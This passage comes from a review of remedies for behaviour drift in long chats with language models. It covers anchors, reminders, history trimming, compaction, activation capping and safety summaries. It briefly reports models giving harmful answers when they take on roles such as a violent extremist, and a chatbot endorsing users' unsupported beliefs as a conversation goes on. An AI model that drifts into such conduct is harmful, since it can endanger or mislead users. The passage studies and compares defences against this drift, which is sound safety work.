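The 87 per cent is probably too favourable, because the same 18 symptoms were used to guide the corrections and to measure the result. The model writing the instructions was also given the recent conversation, so the benefit may have come from that extra information. The target was the student's behaviour at the first measurement, so if the model playing the student had started by doing it badly, the corrections would have preserved the mistake. The method is also expensive to run because it needs repeated ratings and an extra model.

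The effect of a single message didn't last, and the software removed each message after the next reply. With full descriptions on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points between measurements when there was a message and fell by 5.19 when there wasn't, though the second figure includes the early decline before any message. Reminders also don't help every model. In Dongre and colleagues' experiments, they raised the estimated equilibrium of drift for one of the Llama models.

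### An anchor and its placebos

*ContextEcho* tested a remedy that needs to be inserted only once. The remedy, called an anchor, is an exchange of about 78 tokens with two user messages and scripted replies. In the first message, the user tells the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences. In the second, the user asks for commands on a single line and gives an example. The researchers inserted the anchor between a long coding session and their test questions about the assistant.

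They also tried placebos with the same four-message structure but unrelated content, such as converting kilometres to metres. The table gives the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5, where 3 means the reply fully kept the usual assistant manner.

| Inserted text | Score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about converting units | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
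| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

An exchange about converting units produced about a third of the anchor's improvement, so any short, orderly exchange seems to help somewhat. The rest depended on the anchor's content. But one test question asks for the model's favourite programming language, and the anchor includes the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences. A high score therefore shows that the model followed a recent instruction, which is weaker evidence that its usual character had returned in general.

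The anchor's content made almost no difference in tests of strict output formats, such as a table with exact headings. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the format 82.1 per cent of the time with no inserted text, 90.2 per cent with the anchor and 89.4 per cent with the unit-conversion placebo. In a separate test, the anchor's first message restored the assistant's manner but not its adherence to a command format, while the second did the reverse. Each message had some general benefit but mostly fixed the behaviour it mentioned.

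The effect on manner lasted for at least 100 further assistant messages. The effect of reminding the assistant of the session's original goal faded over the same span, and the anchor's benefit for output formats fell from 12.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

The simplest form of attention decay doesn't explain why such a short text works. Most of these tests used about 30,000 characters of context, or very roughly 7,500 tokens, so the anchor was about 1 per cent of the text. Its recent position probably matters more than its length. In a test with four Claude models, putting the same content in the system prompt worked less well than putting it in recent messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.57 with the content in the system prompt and 3.00 with it in recent messages.

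There is less evidence that reminders preserve safe behaviour. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested periodic grounding, a repeated intervention intended to stop a chatbot from endorsing unsupported beliefs. They ran three 12-turn conversations with each of nine simulated users, using periodic grounding, a single safety instruction or no intervention. On a scale from −1 to 4, endorsement was 0.55 points lower with periodic grounding than with no intervention (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73).

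The single instruction did about as well as the repeated one, so the repetition may have been unnecessary, at least over 12 turns. The study is too small to rule out a modest difference. Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts before two models judged the conversations, but a simple test could still often identify the intervention from the chatbot's style. The same differences in style may have influenced the judges.

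### Restating the task in a fresh chat

Once the requirements are clear, the user can also open a new chat and put them all in one message. The models Laban and Hayashi tested kept about 95 per cent of their single-message score when they received all the pieces of an instruction as a list. The list has to be correct, though, and one written by the assistant may carry mistakes from the old chat into the new one.

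Software can restate the task without opening a new chat. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing methods, one that repeats all the user's earlier messages at the final turn and one that repeats them at every turn. The second method quickly fills the context, which after 20 turns would contain 210 user messages, counting repeats, instead of 20.

Setti and colleagues propose labelling each earlier message "confirmed" or "uncertain", according to how relevant it seems to the task. This improved the scores of all three models on all three tasks, by up to 37.7 per cent. However, their method also repeats the whole labelled history at the final turn, which their baseline did not, so the repetition may explain part of the gain. The labels can also be misleading. In their arithmetic example, the user's question, about the percentage of students in hip-hop dance, is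 marked "uncertain". In real use, the software would have to identify the final turn.

### Dropping or summarising old replies

A fresh chat discards everything the user doesn't repeat. A more selective approach keeps the conversation but shortens the assistant's side of it. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. Another model judged each answer against one generated from the full history.

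Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers at least as good as those with the full history, and used about an eighth of the text. The answers were also about 25 per cent shorter, because the models repeated less of their earlier writing. Keeping only the previous exchange often worked too, but deleting the whole history made the answers much worse.

These results make sense if many requests don't depend on much of the history. Huang and colleagues estimated that 36.4 per cent of the later user messages could stand alone. They also found that GPT-5.2 wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply, such as the programming language, in 14.3 per cent of turns, spread over 39 per cent of conversations.

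One test replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of similar length, to check whether length was causing the problem. The problem disappeared in every case retested. This shows that the content of the replies was necessary for the problem to occur, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over code that is no longer there.

### When trimming helps and when it hurts

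A sliding window keeps only the most recent part of the conversation, sometimes with the system prompt. It removes old facts along with old mistakes, so its value depends on how much the next reply relies on those facts.

In Serval's ledger, for example, a model with a window of 50 steps could still continue the count, which needs only the latest number, but it could not detect many of the repeated codes.

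A simple calculation shows how easily the loss can outweigh the gain. Let f be the error rate with the full history, w the error rate with a window that contains everything the reply needs, and m the error rate when something necessary is missing. If a share q of replies need something older than the window, the average error rate with the window is

w(1 − q) + mq

The window helps only if this is below f. If f is 10 per cent, w is 6 per cent and m is 70 per cent, the window makes things worse once q exceeds 6.25 per cent, or one reply in sixteen. Mittal's compressed arrangement, in which success fell faster as tasks got longer, may be an example of this.

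The balance varies by task, as the mixed effects of replacing old replies with "Acknowledged" showed. A sliding window also selects replies by age alone, and age is a poor guide to which replies should go. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* found a correlation of only −0.005 between the effect of editing a single reply and that reply's distance from the final request.

Huang and colleagues trained a filter to decide at each turn whether to keep the assistant's old replies. It estimates the probability P that the full history will produce the better answer and subtracts a penalty for length:

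S = P − λ(l / l̄)

Here l is the length of the old replies, l̄ is the average length and λ sets how much the length matters. The software keeps the old replies if S is at least a threshold τ. For example, if P is 0.3, λ is 0.1 and the history is twice the average length, S is 0.1, so the software drops the replies if τ is 0.15. The filter kept more than 99 per cent of the performance of always using the full history, but used 87 per cent of the tokens. It was less risky than using summaries, but lost most of their token savings.

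Removing old mistakes from the conversation may matter less for models that reason before answering, since reasoning eliminated the effect of earlier errors in the running-sum task.

### Does compaction reset the assistant?

Compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, happened 169 times in the coding sessions that *ContextEcho* collected. The drift score changed by an average of only −0.03 points from just before a compaction to just after (95 per cent confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019). A complete reset would have produced a much larger fall, because the average drift in these tests was about 0.165 points.

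This makes sense if coding work in general causes the drift, because the context still describes coding work after compaction. These questions did not measure accuracy, so compaction may still improve it.

Compressing old material can help when developers also train the model to use the compressed version. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. The conversation quality of one model, PersonaPlex, fell from 4.90 to 1.08 out of 5 over ten minutes.

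They trained three such models to imitate copies of themselves that restarted about every two minutes with a summary of the conversation. This reduced the decline over ten minutes, but the models still broke down badly in 20-minute conversations. When the models also kept recent speech in full and compressed older speech, they stayed coherent for all 20 minutes. The compression used the model's internal representations rather than a written summary, so an ordinary user could not add it to a chat.

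### Limiting movement inside the model

The researchers who identified the Assistant Axis also developed activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end. The software changes the activations h at selected layers while the model processes each token:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position h · v is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and the activations don't change. Otherwise, the formula moves them along the axis until their position is τ.

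For example, suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, v is (1, 0) and τ is 4. Activations of (6, 5) stay as they are. The first number in (2, 5) is two below τ, so the software changes the activations to (4, 5). The second number stays the same, which is meant to leave the model's other abilities intact.

To choose the limit τ, the researchers measured the positions of 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and some from models playing roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the default assistant's average position, so it probably alters many ordinary replies slightly, as well as the extreme ones.

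The cap worked best when applied to several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). It reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in a test of 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a role likely to answer it, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence.

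A cut of 60 per cent still leaves many harmful answers. Before capping, these prompts drew harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A rate of 70 per cent would fall to 28 per cent, while the same questions without a role drew harmful answers at most 4.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also picked the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so those settings might do a little worse on new prompts.

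Nearly all of this evidence concerns roles that a prompt assigns all at once. The evidence on gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations, in which the capped models gave safer replies. Capping also works in only one direction, towards the default assistant. The characters in *Persistent Personas?* drifted that way, and capping would push them further. Only someone with access to the model's activations can use capping, which rules out most developers who build on commercial models.

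### Tracking risk across conversations

Some requests are dangerous only because of something the user said earlier. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) gives the example of a user who feels invincible after going without sleep. If the user mentions the lost sleep in one chat and the feeling of invincibility in another, each message may look harmless by itself.

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. It also trained ChatGPT to respond to the notes, for example by refusing to give details or calming the situation.

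In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 per cent for harm to others and by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates for these results or for those from single long conversations. If the 52 per cent is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 91 per cent. The figures also don't separate the benefit of the notes from that of the extra training.

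The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with a user in a later chat, and starting a new chat wouldn't remove it. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the notes, but that test would mostly miss such rare errors. Notes about people's mental health are also sensitive data, even if the company keeps them only briefly.

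A fresh chat removes the text that may have weakened the assistant's safeguards, while a safety summary keeps the facts those safeguards depend on. A developer could combine them by clearing a long conversation and carrying over a short, accurate note about the risk.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists the cause that each remedy addresses most directly and rates the evidence that it works.

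| Remedy | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Anything that builds up in the context | Indirect, and no help with early failures |
| Short reminder or full persona description | Fading influence of the system prompt | Moderate, from 1,200 simulated conversations with one type of persona |
| Specific correction | Changes in particular behaviours | Promising, but the same questionnaire guided and scored it |
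| Inserted anchor | Change of manner after long coding work | Strong for the behaviour it mentions, weak for anything else |
| Periodic grounding | A user's unsupported beliefs | Weak, from 27 simulated conversations |
| Restating the task in a fresh chat | Information in pieces, and early wrong guesses | Strong for tasks with checkable answers |
| Dropping or summarising old replies | The model's own earlier mistakes | Moderate, with harm on some tasks |
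| Compaction | Long input | No effect on manner in 169 cases |
| Activation capping | Movement away from the default assistant | Moderate for assigned roles, weak for gradual drift |
| Safety summaries | Warning signs in earlier conversations | Moderate, from company tests without starting rates |
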